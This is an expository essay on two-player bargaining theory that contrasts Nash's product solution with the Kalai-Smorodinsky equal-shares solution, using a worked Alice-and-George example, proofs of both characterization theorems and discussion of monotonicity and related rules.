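# The Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution: the ideal point, the maxmin reading and the dual-self reading

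## Bargaining problems and Nash's solution

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a rule for settling a bargain between people who would all gain from agreeing but who want different agreements. It gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed it in 1975 as an alternative to the rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. They kept Nash's model of a bargain, his way of measuring what the players want, and three of his four axioms.

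### The model

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Examples include an employer and a labour union, or two countries negotiating over trade. He heavily idealized the problem by assuming that both people are highly rational, fully know each other's tastes, and are equally skilled at bargaining.

Nash then represented every possible agreement as a point on a graph. The coordinates of each point are the two players' utilities, which are numbers that measure how much each player wants the outcome. The feasible set is the set of all these points. The model also includes a disagreement point, which records the utilities the players get if they fail to agree. As Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, an agreement requires everyone's consent, whereas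 any one player can cause disagreement by refusing.

A player who has little to fear from disagreement is in a stronger bargaining position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes an example from a 1954 lecture by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Luke and Matthew both want a limited resource, and if they fail to agree, each tries to take all of it. That clash is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew can use the threat of it to press for more.

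A bargaining problem consists only of a feasible set and a disagreement point. If a wage dispute and a trade negotiation have the same feasible set and disagreement point, they count as the same problem and have the same answer. Kıbrıs notes that critics of the field have objected to this. A bargaining solution is a function that assigns to each bargaining problem one point in its feasible set.

Theorists usually assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They assume this because players can agree to lotteries. Suppose a couple cannot decide between the park and the cinema. They can agree to toss a coin, and if each of them values the toss at the average of the two outings, the toss lies halfway between the outings on the graph. A biased coin can give any other point on the line between them. Theorists also assume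 that the set is closed and bounded, which guarantees that a "best" point exists. Finally, they assume that at least one agreement leaves both players better off than disagreement.

An agreement is Pareto optimal if no feasible agreement is better for one player and worse for none. A feasible set is comprehensive if the players can throw gains away, meaning that whenever a point is feasible, so is every point that gives no player more than that point and no player less than the disagreement point. Comprehensiveness is mostly a convenience, since it adds no agreement that a sensible player would prefer but gives the set a regular shape that several proofs depend on.

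### Utilities without a common unit

The numbers on the graph are utilities, an idea Nash took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* showed how to construct a person's utilities from choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility depends on which lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam you would find exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

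Your preferences determine your utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit. We could have assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead of 0 and 1, and Bangkok would then get 4.

This matters once there are two people. Suppose I rank the holidays as you do and am indifferent to the same lottery. The three might range from terrible to wonderful for me, but only from bad to slightly less bad for you. We would still make identical choices, so data about choices could not reveal the difference. Without a further assumption, it is meaningless in this theory to say that I gain more from Cardiff than you do.

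Theorists set each player's utility at the disagreement point to zero and work with gains, where a player's gain is the utility of an agreement minus the utility of disagreement. The unit of utility is still arbitrary, so they also require scale invariance, which means that changing the units in which a player's utility is measured must not change the agreement chosen. In the lecture slides *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) gives the usual rationale that the outcome should depend on the players' preferences and not on how those preferences are written down.

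### Alice and George

A small example makes this concrete. Alice and George must choose among three options. Option A pays Alice $60 and George $80, option B pays them $50 and $110, and option C pays them $30 and $150. If they fail to agree, Alice gets $30 and George $80. Each values money in proportion to its amount, and neither can pass money to the other. Subtracting the disagreement payments leaves these gains:

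| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| George's gain | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The disagreement point is now (0, 0). Alice and George can also mix the options, by lottery or by taking turns, so the feasible set is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (30, 0), (20, 30) and (0, 70). It is convex and comprehensive. If x is Alice's gain and y is George's, the Pareto optimal agreements lie along the edges y = 90 − 3x, from A to B, and y = 70 − 2x, from B to C. Each unit that Alice gives up brings George 3 units on the first edge and only 2 on the second.

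Suppose an arbitrator maximizes the total gain. The totals are 30 for A, 50 for B and 70 for C, so the arbitrator picks C and George takes everything. If we record George's gains in a unit four times as large, his 30 becomes 7.5 and his 70 becomes 17.5, but his preferences don't change. The totals are now 30, 27.5 and 17.5, so the same arbitrator picks A and Alice takes everything. Adding up raw gains therefore violates scale invariance. Measuring both gains in dollars doesn't solve the problem, because a dollar could matter far more to Alice than to George, and the theory has no measure of that difference.

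### Nash's four axioms and his theorem

Nash did not argue directly for any particular agreement. He wrote down general properties that a solution ought to have, and then proved that only one solution has them all. In the vocabulary that later authors settled on, the properties are:

- Pareto optimality: the chosen agreement is Pareto optimal. (Nash's own wording is slightly weaker and rules out only agreements that both players could improve on.)
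- Symmetry: if swapping the two players leaves the bargaining problem as it was, they receive equal gains.
- Scale invariance, as above. Nash built this into his set-up without numbering it as an assumption; Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, is among those who list it as a separate condition.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the chosen agreement stays feasible when others are removed, it stays chosen.

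Nash offered a short defence of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If two rational people would settle on a particular bargain from a wide range, they should be willing to promise each other in advance not to pursue certain other bargains, since they would not have struck those anyway. This promise shrinks the feasible set but should not change the bargain they reach.

Nash proved that exactly one solution satisfies all four axioms. It selects the agreement with the largest product of the players' gains, among the feasible agreements that leave neither player worse off than disagreement.

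On the edge from B to C, the product of Alice's and George's gains is x(70 − 2x) = 70x − 2x², which peaks where 70 − 4x = 0, at x = 17.5. George's gain is then 35 and the product is 612.5. On the edge from A to B, the product is x(90 − 3x), which decreases from B to A, so its maximum is 600, at B. Nash's solution is therefore (17.5, 35). They reach it by choosing option B with probability 7/8 and option C with probability 1/8.

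George gains twice as many dollars as Alice because each dollar she gives up along that edge becomes two for him, not because the rule favours him. If the two could pass money between them, they could trade gains one for one. They would then choose option C for its total of 70, and George would hand over enough for each to gain 35. Nash noted this equal split of money profits as a special case.

### Why only the product works

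The product rule satisfies the axioms. Raising one player's gain without lowering the other's raises the product, as long as both gains are positive. Measuring George's gains in a different unit multiplies every product by the same number, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Removing any of the other agreements also leaves it with the largest product. Because the feasible set is convex, the product is largest at a single point, which in a symmetric problem must lie on the line of equal gains.

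Proving the other half of the theorem, that no other rule satisfies the four axioms, takes more ingenuity. We take any rule that satisfies them and apply it to Alice and George.

We first count Alice's gains in units of 17.5 and George's in units of 35, so that Nash's point becomes (1, 1). Option A moves to about (1.71, 0), option B to about (1.14, 0.86) and option C to (0, 2). No feasible point now has coordinates that add up to more than 2. This holds in every bargaining problem rescaled this way, because if there were such a point, a small step towards it from (1, 1) would stay inside the convex feasible set and raise the product above 1, its maximum.

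So the feasible set fits inside the triangle of points whose coordinates are non-negative and add up to at most 2. Nash drew a large square at this step; Demuynck's lecture notes, *Bargaining Solutions*, use the triangle instead. The triangle is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality the rule must select (1, 1) from it. The feasible set also contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must select the same point from the feasible set. By scale invariance, the choice in the original units is (17.5, 35), which is Nash's solution.

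In the original units, the triangle extends to (35, 0), although Alice can gain at most 30. The proof therefore adds some outcomes that are attractive to Alice and then removes them, assuming that this makes no difference to her. Kalai and Smorodinsky disputed this step.

Roth showed that Pareto optimality can be replaced by a milder condition, that both players gain something. Suppose a rule selected an agreement z when another agreement t was better for one player and no worse for the other. We can shrink the players' utility scales until t lands where z was. If the set of feasible agreements is comprehensive, the shrunken set fits inside the old one and still contains z, so z remains the choice by independence of irrelevant alternatives. But by scale invariance, the choice should have shrunk with the set, to a point below z. These conclusions contradict each other, so the rule cannot have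 selected z.

Dropping symmetry allows a family of weighted rules, which raise each player's gain to a power before multiplying the gains. Economists interpret the powers as bargaining strength. With a power of 0.4 for Alice and 0.6 for George, the agreement moves from (17.5, 35) to (14, 42).

Under scale invariance, the outcome does not change when a player's utilities are expressed in different units, but it can change when a player's attitude to risk does. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and must agree on its tariff on European goods. Let the tariff t run from 0 to 1, with a utility of t for the country and 1 − t for the Union. Nash's solution is a tariff of 1/2. Doubling the Union's utilities leaves the tariff at 1/2. But if the country becomes more averse to risk, so that its utility is the square root of t, the tariff drops to 1/3. In problems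 of this kind, Nash's solution generally gives a player less when that player is more averse to risk. This is believable as a description of hard bargaining, but much harder to defend as a principle of fairness.

### Forecast or arbitrator's rule

Nash's paper supports reading his solution either as a forecast or as a standard of fairness. He defined a solution as the satisfaction each person "should expect to get" from the situation, which sounds like a forecast, but he also described the solution point as representing fair bargains. Kıbrıs distinguishes the two readings. On the first, a solution describes what bargainers will do, and it can be tested against real negotiations. On the second, it is advice an arbitrator might give, and the test is whether the advice is good. Some axioms suit both readings. For example, neither rational bargainers nor a decent arbitrator will pass up a gain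 that leaves nobody worse off.

Nash also worked on forecasting how bargaining turns out. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), he set out a second route to a solution, which starts from a model of the negotiation instead of from axioms. Applied economists mostly use his solution as a forecast. According to Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, they commonly assume this outcome when firms bargain with unions over wages, or health insurers with hospitals over prices.

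Peitler also raises a difficulty for the arbitrator's reading. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's solution is to toss a coin. But if the arbitrator has von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences, she values the toss at the average of the two outcomes, which cannot exceed the value of the better one. She might be indifferent to tossing the coin, but she can never strictly prefer it to choosing the better outcome. The same is true of the 7/8 and 1/8 lottery that Alice and George end up with, at least if they draw lots instead of taking turns. Peitler points out that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem.

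One reply is that the coin is fair, and that the arbitrator is there to be fair. Peitler answers that the coin appeals to us largely because people like to see that they had a chance and because a public toss restrains a biased arbitrator. He doubts that a secret toss by an arbitrator known to be impartial would keep enough appeal to justify giving up expected utility. I think this depends on whether an equal chance is worth something to the loser in its own right, and the axioms of expected utility cannot settle that question, since they are what is in dispute. The forecasting reading avoids the difficulty, because two people who each maximize their own expected utility need not behave, as a pair, like one person who does.

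## The ideal point and the solution defined from it

The proof of Nash's theorem raises Alice's largest possible gain from 30 to 35 and then lowers it again, but the agreement stays at (17.5, 35) throughout. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule that compares each player's gain with the most that player could have gained, so a change in Alice's largest possible gain can change the agreement.

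### The ideal point

A player's largest possible gain is the most that player can get from a feasible agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The ideal point lists these largest gains, so for two players it is a = (a₁, a₂). Alice's largest gain is 30, under option A, and George's is 70, under option C, so their ideal point is (30, 70). They cannot both get these gains, because George gains nothing under A and Alice gains nothing under C. The ideal point is feasible only when a single agreement is best for both players, in which case they have nothing to bargain over.

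The condition about the disagreement point affects the solution. Suppose there were a fourth option, D, that paid Alice $70 and George $50. Her gain would be 40 and his would be −30, so George would refuse it and keep his $80. On the graph, D lies on the line from B through A, below George's zero, and it adds no agreement that both players would accept. But if we counted D, Alice's largest possible gain would rise to 40, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give her about 18.7 instead of 16.2, even though George can veto D.

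Demuynck's lecture notes leave such agreements out of the problem because the player who loses by them will reject them. According to the summary *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), Kalai and Smorodinsky did the same in their paper. Kıbrıs mentions a 1978 variant by Kalai and Rosenthal that takes each player's maximum over the whole feasible set and so would count option D. Trockel (2009), in *An Axiomatization of the Sequential Raiffa Solution*, uses this variant to show that a rule can leave every player at least as well off as under disagreement and still depend on agreements that do not.

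### The highest feasible point on the line

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the highest feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. At every point on this line, the players' gains, x₁ and x₂, are equal shares of their ideal gains, a₁ and a₂, so x₁/a₁ = x₂/a₂. Equivalently, the solution is the agreement that makes the smaller of the two shares as large as possible.

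For Alice and George the line is y = (7/3)x, where x is her gain and y is his. It meets the edge from B to C where (7/3)x = 70 − 2x, which gives x = 210/13 and y = 490/13. The solution is about (16.2, 37.7), and each player's share is 7/13, or about 0.538. They can reach this solution by choosing option B with probability 21/26 and option C with probability 5/26.

Nash's solution gives Alice 17.5/30 = 0.583 of her largest possible gain and George 35/70 = 0.5 of his. Equalizing these shares lowers Alice's gain by about 1.3 and raises George's by about 2.7. Recording George's gains in a different unit multiplies both his gain and his largest possible gain by the same factor, so his share does not change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is therefore scale invariant, like Nash's.

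Like Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives more to players who are less averse to risk. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, Nash's tariff fell from 1/2 to 1/3 when the candidate country became more averse to risk. The Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff t also starts at 1/2. Each side's largest possible gain is still 1 after the change, so t must satisfy √t = 1 − t, which gives a tariff of about 0.38. The country still loses by being more cautious, but less than under Nash's rule.

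A better fallback helps a player in two ways under this rule. Suppose George would get $100 instead of $80 if the talks failed. The line then starts from a point that is better for him. Alice's largest possible gain also drops, from 30 to about 23.3, because agreements that leave George with less than $100 no longer count. Her gain at the solution falls from 16.2 to 12.1, but would have fallen only to 13.6 if her largest possible gain had stayed at 30.

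### Why the point exists and why nobody can improve on it

The proof is easier to follow if we plot shares instead of gains. Option A is then at (1, 0), option B at about (0.67, 0.43) and option C at (0, 1). The ideal point is at (1, 1), and the line from the disagreement point to it is the diagonal of a square.

The solution is (T, T), where T is the largest number t for which (t, t) is feasible. Zero is one such number, since the disagreement point is feasible, and none is above 1. A largest one exists because the feasible set is closed and bounded, and it is unique because a set of numbers has only one largest member. The argument so far does not use convexity, and it works for any number of players.

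Proving Pareto optimality takes more work. Suppose, for contradiction, that some feasible agreement z is better than (T, T) for one player and no worse for the other.

1. T is below 1, because no agreement improves on shares of (1, 1).
2. The shares at z are unequal, because otherwise z would be a higher point on the diagonal than (T, T). Say that Alice's share is the larger one. (If George's is larger, swap the names.)
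3. Let q be a feasible agreement that gives George his largest possible gain, so that his share is 1. Alice's share at q is below 1, because otherwise (1, 1) would be feasible and T would be 1.
4. So z lies on Alice's side of the diagonal and q lies on George's side. The feasible set is convex and therefore contains the whole segment from z to q.
5. In a plane, a segment that joins points on opposite sides of a line must cross the line. The segment from z to q therefore contains a point (s, s) on the diagonal.
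6. George's share is at least T at z and is 1 at q, so it is above T everywhere between them. Hence s is greater than T, although T was the largest number for which (T, T) is feasible.

For example, gains of (15, 35) are on the diagonal, with both shares at 0.5, but they are not the highest feasible point on it. Gains of (16.5, 37) are feasible and better for both players, with shares of 0.55 and about 0.53. The path from there towards option C, where George has everything, follows the edge from B to C and crosses the diagonal at shares of 7/13, which is above 0.5.

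The fifth step works only in two dimensions. In three dimensions, a segment can pass beside a line without touching it, and Pareto optimality is no longer guaranteed with three players.

### Equal gains, equal losses and the largest sum of shares

Three other rules provide a contrast with equal shares. The equal-gain rule, or egalitarian solution, chooses the highest feasible point at which both players gain the same amount. The equal-loss rule chooses the highest feasible point at which both players fall short of their largest possible gains by the same amount. The relative utilitarian solution chooses the agreement with the largest sum of shares.

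| Rule | Gains (Alice, George) | Shares (Alice, George) | Depends on utility units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (16.2, 37.7) | 0.54, 0.54 | No |
| Nash | (17.5, 35) | 0.58, 0.50 | No |
| Equal gains | (22.5, 22.5) | 0.75, 0.32 | Yes |
| Equal losses | (10, 50) | 0.33, 0.71 | Yes |
| Largest sum of shares | (20, 30) | 0.67, 0.43 | No |

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes the first two of these alternatives as equality of gain and equality of sacrifice. Both sound fair, but they give very different results in this example, and both require a common unit of utility. Suppose we again record George's gains in a unit four times as large, so that his 70 becomes 17.5. The equal-gain rule then gives Alice about 11.7 instead of 22.5, because George needs far more dollars to match her gain. The equal-loss rule gives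 her 20 instead of 10, because George must give up more dollars to match her loss.

Rachmilevitch notes that these rules make sense when utilities stand for willingness to pay, measured on a fixed common scale. To keep scale invariance alongside them, he suggests imagining that each bargaining problem belongs to its own group of players, whose utilities are already in the right common units. Scale invariance then becomes a principle of justice across groups. When two people divide a pie, for instance, it means that your share should not depend on how intensely the other person wants the pie.

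The equal-gain rule has another weakness, which comes from the direction of its line. If option A were withdrawn, Alice could gain at most 20. If George could throw gains away, the rule would then choose (20, 20), even though option B gives him 30 without reducing her gain. If he could not, the only feasible point with equal gains would be disagreement. The proof above fails for this rule because Alice's and George's best agreements can both lie on the same side of the equal-gain line, whereas they always lie on opposite sides of a line that points at the ideal point, or on the line itself.

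Lahiri (1989), in *Egalitarian Departures from the Ideal Point*, proposed the equal-loss rule as advice for an arbitrator. The rule takes the ideal point as a target and has both players fall short of it by equal amounts. In 1973, Yu had proposed a family of rules that, as Kıbrıs describes them, choose the feasible agreement closest to the ideal point. Each rule measures distance using a number p, by raising each player's loss to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. With p = 2 this is ordinary distance, and Alice and George end up at (6, 58). As p grows, the larger loss dominates and the agreement approaches (10, 50), the point of equal losses. As p falls towards 1, the rule approaches minimizing the sum of the losses, which is the same as maximizing total gain and gives George everything. All of Yu's rules depend on the units.

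The relative utilitarian solution avoids this problem by adding shares instead of raw gains. The shares add up to 1 at options A and C, about 1.077 at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and about 1.095 at option B, so the relative utilitarian solution is B. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* gives a practical reason for rescaling gains into shares. If an arbitrator adds up raw utilities, players can manipulate the result by declaring theirs in different units.

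The same rescaling turns both the equal-gain rule and the equal-loss rule into the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* calls relative egalitarianism. When we measure each player's gain as a share of their largest possible gain, both players have a maximum of 1, so they fall short of it by equal amounts exactly when their shares are equal. Equal gain and equal sacrifice therefore no longer conflict if we accept shares as the right measure.

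### Raiffa's arbitration schemes

Howard Raiffa arrived at the rule more than twenty years before Kalai and Smorodinsky. He wrote a dissertation at the University of Michigan, *Arbitration Schemes for Generalized Two-Person Games* (1952), and published a chapter with the same title in 1953. According to Roth, in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979), Raiffa meant his solutions for an impartial arbiter settling a dispute, whereas Nash was modelling what rational players would expect. Roth credits Raiffa with the rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky with the axioms that single it out. He adds that Crott proposed the same rule in 1971, based on experimental results, and that a 1976 Russian paper attributed it to the game theorist Germeier.

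Trockel qualifies the credit given to Raiffa. He finds four solutions in Raiffa's work, one of which is the variant that takes each maximum over the whole feasible set. The figure in the 1953 chapter also fits the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but only because the two versions of the ideal point coincide in the problem it depicts. They also coincide for Alice and George when there is no option D.

Another of the four, the sequential Raiffa solution, is easy to confuse with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It starts halfway between the two players' favourite agreements, which for Alice and George is (15, 35). From there, Alice could get 17.5 if George stayed at 35, and George could get 40 if Alice stayed at 15. The next step goes halfway between those two possibilities, to (16.25, 37.5), which is Pareto optimal, so the procedure stops. In other problems it may take many more steps. The result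 here differs from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution by less than 20 cents for either player. Trockel reports that Martin Shubik's 1984 textbook introduced the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution by its axioms and then illustrated it with Raiffa's sequential procedure, although the two give different answers in Shubik's own example.

The names are also confusing. Lahiri (1987), in *A Generalization of the Raiffa - Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution in Two Person Bargaining Games*, names the rule after Raiffa, Kalai and Smorodinsky, while *Axiomatic Characterizations of the Raiffa and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* treats Raiffa's solution as separate.

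### Claim, reference point or unit of measurement

It is odd to settle a bargain using a point the players cannot reach. Roth sees the ideal point as reflecting the players' "potential aspirations", and Kıbrıs calls it the aspiration point. Driesen, Perea and Peters (2009), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with loss aversion*, call it the utopia point. These names suggest different reasons why it should influence the agreement.

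The ideal point can be read as a pair of claims, and the philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of the social contract on this idea. In his theory, each party first claims the most it could possibly get from cooperation, and the parties then make concessions. A player's relative concession is the fraction of the claim that the player gives up, which is 1 minus the player's share. David Braybrooke, discussing Gauthier, observes that the largest equal relative advantage and the smallest equal relative concession give the same solution, because both fractions have the same denominator. At that solution, Alice and George each concede 6/13 of their claims.

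But it is hard to see what entitles Alice to claim 30, since she can have it only if George agrees to gain nothing, and he has no reason to agree to that. Leaving out agreements below the disagreement point removes the claims that George would refuse, but keeps those he is merely indifferent to. Alice's claim can also depend on an option that the players wouldn't use. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution they mix options B and C and never use A. Yet if A were withdrawn, Alice's largest possible gain would fall to 20 and the solution would move to about (12.7, 44.5). Someone who believes in claims will accept this because Alice has lost her best prospect, but others will ask why losing an unused option should leave her with less.

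The ideal point might instead be a reference point, a level against which players judge what they get. The equal-loss rule and Yu's rules use it this way. But it makes a poor reference point in the psychological sense, since any agreement short of it would count as a loss for somebody. Driesen and colleagues keep the two ideas apart. They study players who lose extra utility when they get less than a reference level, which is what each player expects to get from the bargain. They prove that there is always exactly one agreement that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would select if both players expected it. Suppose that Alice loses one extra unit of utility for each unit by which she falls short of her expectation, and that George has no such loss aversion. By their formula, Alice then gains about 13.4 instead of 16.2, because disagreement is now more painful for her, which weakens her position.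 The ideal point stays at (30, 70).

The most modest view is that the ideal point only supplies units of measurement, 30 for Alice and 70 for George. This fits the rule, because the direction of the line depends only on the ratio between the two numbers. If we ruled out every agreement that gives Alice more than 24 or George more than 56, the ideal point would become (24, 56), which is on the same line, and the solution would not move. Driesen and colleagues turn this property into an axiom.

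Even so, a defender of equal shares has to explain why a player's largest possible gain is the right unit. Rachmilevitch asks of utilities without a common scale, "what reason is there to equate meaningless numbers?" Dividing each number by its largest possible value makes the rule scale invariant, but it doesn't show that half of Alice's range is worth as much as half of George's. Other units would also make a rule scale invariant. The proof of Nash's theorem measures Alice's gains in units of 17.5 and George's in units of 35, and in those units Nash's solution is also an equal split. One answer is that players have a claim to their largest possible gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky's answer was an axiom about how an agreement should change when a player's possibilities improve.

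## Monotonicity, the axiom that singles the solution out

Kalai and Smorodinsky based their axiom on the objection that Nash's rule can give a player less when that player's possibilities improve.

### When better possibilities bring a smaller gain

Their example compares two bargaining problems, both with disagreement point (0, 0) and ideal point (1, 1), so each player's gain equals that player's share. In the summary *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems*, the smaller feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), and the larger set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). The table shows the most player 2 can gain at different levels of player 1's gain.

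| Player 1's gain | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2's best gain, smaller set | 1 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Player 2's best gain, larger set | 1 | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.73 | 0.7 |

Whatever player 1 demands, player 2 can do at least as well in the larger set as in the smaller one. Yet Nash's rule chooses (0.75, 0.75) from the smaller set and (1, 0.7) from the larger one, so player 2's gain drops. Kalai and Smorodinsky thought that player 2 had good reason to demand more in the larger set. Their own rule also chooses (0.75, 0.75) from the smaller set, but it chooses (10/13, 10/13) from the larger one, which raises both players' gains to about 0.77.

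Nash's rule gives player 2 less in the larger set because player 2 can now raise player 1's gain by giving up much less. At (0.75, 0.775), player 2 can raise player 1's gain to 1 by giving up only 0.075. Player 1's gain then grows by a third and player 2's shrinks by about a tenth, so the product rises. In the smaller set, raising player 1's gain to 1 would have left player 2 with nothing. A defender of Nash's rule can therefore say that player 2 gives up little and player 1 gains a lot. But the larger set also contains agreements that are better for both players than the old one, so player 2 does not have to lose.

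Deng (2014), in *A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods*, uses the same example with all the numbers multiplied by 100, and then varies it. He keeps the smaller set and adds one agreement that gives player 1 the full gain of 1 and player 2 some smaller amount. In the original units, his results include these:

| Added agreement | Nash's rule | Kalai-Smorodinsky rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
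| (1, 0.6) | (1, 0.6) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| (1, 0.7) | (1, 0.7) | (0.77, 0.77) |

In the middle row, Nash's rule violates monotonicity more severely than in the 1975 example, because player 2 loses a fifth of the original gain. The row also shows that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can stay the same when the feasible set grows.

### The axiom and its limits

Individual monotonicity rules out losses of this kind. Take two bargaining problems, S and T, with the same disagreement point. For any gain x of player 1, let g_S(x) be the most that player 2 can gain in S while player 1 gains at least x, and define g_T(x) the same way for T. Suppose that player 1's largest possible gain is the same in both problems and that g_S(x) ≤ g_T(x) for every x. Then the solution must give player 2 at least as large a gain in T as in S. The same must hold with the players' roles exchanged.

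Kıbrıs states the axiom more simply, requiring that a player get no less in T than in S if T contains S and the other player's largest possible gain is the same in both. For two players and comprehensive sets, the two versions are equivalent. If player 2's best gain for each gain of player 1 is at least as high in T as in S, then T contains S, because player 2 can throw away the excess.

The axiom protects only the player whose possibilities improve, and the other player may lose. If option C paid George $160 instead of $150, his gain there would be 80, while Alice's largest possible gain would still be 30. The ideal point would move to (30, 80), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move from (16.2, 37.7) to about (15.5, 41.3). Alice would lose about 67 cents even though all her earlier agreements were still available. Nash's solution would also give her less, moving from (17.5, 35) to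 (16, 40).

A stronger axiom, which Kıbrıs calls strong monotonicity, requires that no player ever lose when the feasible set grows. No rule satisfies it together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, as an example shows. Let the feasible gains be all non-negative x and y with x + 2y ≤ 2 and 2x + y ≤ 2. This set is symmetric, so the players must get (2/3, 2/3). Now drop the condition 2x + y ≤ 2. The set grows into a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). If we count player 1's gains in units of 2, this triangle is symmetric too, so each player must get half of their largest possible gain. In the original units this is (1, 1/2), so player 2 has lost 1/6.

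If we give up scale invariance instead, we can keep strong monotonicity. Kalai showed in 1977 that the equal-gain rule is the only symmetric rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, meets a weak form of Pareto optimality and does not depend on where each player's utility scale has its zero. Individual monotonicity gives up part of the protection that strong monotonicity offers, but it does not require a common unit of utility.

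### The theorem and its proof

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that the rule of equal shares is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity.

We first check that the rule satisfies the axioms. We already proved Pareto optimality with the crossing segment argument, and scale invariance holds because shares have no units. Symmetry holds because both players in a symmetric problem have the same largest possible gain, so equal shares give them equal gains.

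To prove individual monotonicity, suppose George's possibilities improve while Alice's largest possible gain stays the same. George's largest possible gain cannot have fallen, so if the rule now gave him a smaller gain, his share would be smaller too. Alice's share equals his, so her share and her gain would also shrink. Both players would then be worse off than at the old agreement, which is still feasible, contradicting Pareto optimality.

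It remains to show that no other rule satisfies the axioms. Take any rule that does, and apply it to Alice and George.

1. Plot shares instead of gains, as before, so that the ideal point is (1, 1). By scale invariance, we can convert back at the end.
2. Consider the smaller feasible set with corners at (0, 0), option A at (1, 0), the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution at (7/13, 7/13) and option C at (0, 1). It lies inside the full feasible set because the full set is convex and contains all four corners. It is also symmetric, and its ideal point is still (1, 1).
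3. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the rule must choose (7/13, 7/13) from the smaller set.
4. Now return to the full set. George's largest possible gain has not changed, so by individual monotonicity Alice must get at least 7/13. Alice's largest possible gain has not changed either, so George must also get at least 7/13.
5. In the full set, (7/13, 7/13) is Pareto optimal, so no other feasible agreement gives both players at least 7/13. The rule must choose it. In the original units, this is (16.2, 37.7).

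The same steps work for every two-player problem. If the feasible set is comprehensive, it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) after rescaling, because each player can reach their largest possible gain while the other throws away any gain of their own.

Nash's proof starts with a symmetric set that contains the feasible set and removes agreements, whereas this proof starts with a symmetric set inside the feasible set and adds them, so it needs an axiom about adding agreements rather than removing them. The ideal point stays at (1, 1) as agreements are added, so the theorem needs only a weaker axiom, as Roth noticed in 1979. Kıbrıs calls this axiom restricted monotonicity. It requires that neither player lose when the feasible set grows and the ideal point does not move. Nash's rule violates even this axiom, since both sets in the 1975 example have the ideal point (1, 1).

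Symmetry makes the line straight. Without it, we can replace the diagonal with any other curve that rises steadily from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and choose the point where the curve leaves the feasible set. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, credits this family of rules to Peters and Tijs. For example, if George's share had to equal the square of Alice's, the agreement would be about (19.8, 30.4). This rule still satisfies individual monotonicity, but it is built to favour Alice.

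### A limit that the old agreement already respects

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives in exchange for monotonicity. Suppose a new regulation forbids agreements that give George more than 40. The feasible set loses its upper part, and its corners are now (0, 0), (30, 0), (20, 30), (15, 40) and (0, 40). The old agreement gives George 37.7, so it is still feasible.

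But the ideal point drops from (30, 70) to (30, 40). The line from the disagreement point is now y = (4/3)x, and it meets the edge y = 90 − 3x at x = 270/13 and y = 360/13. The new solution is about (20.8, 27.7), which Alice and George can reach by choosing option B with probability 12/13 and option A with probability 1/13. Both shares are 9/13, or about 0.69. George's gain falls by exactly $10 and Alice's rises by about $4.60. Nash's solution stays at (17.5, 35).

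Nash's argument for independence fits this case well. If Alice and George would settle on 37.7 for George, promising beforehand not to ask for more than 40 should cost him nothing. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule the promise costs him $10, so he will refuse to make it. Alice has a reason to lobby for limits that their agreement would have met anyway. An arbitrator who uses the rule must also establish the best outcome that each player could have had. This may be hard for agreements that nobody intends to sign, and each player has a reason to dispute the answer.

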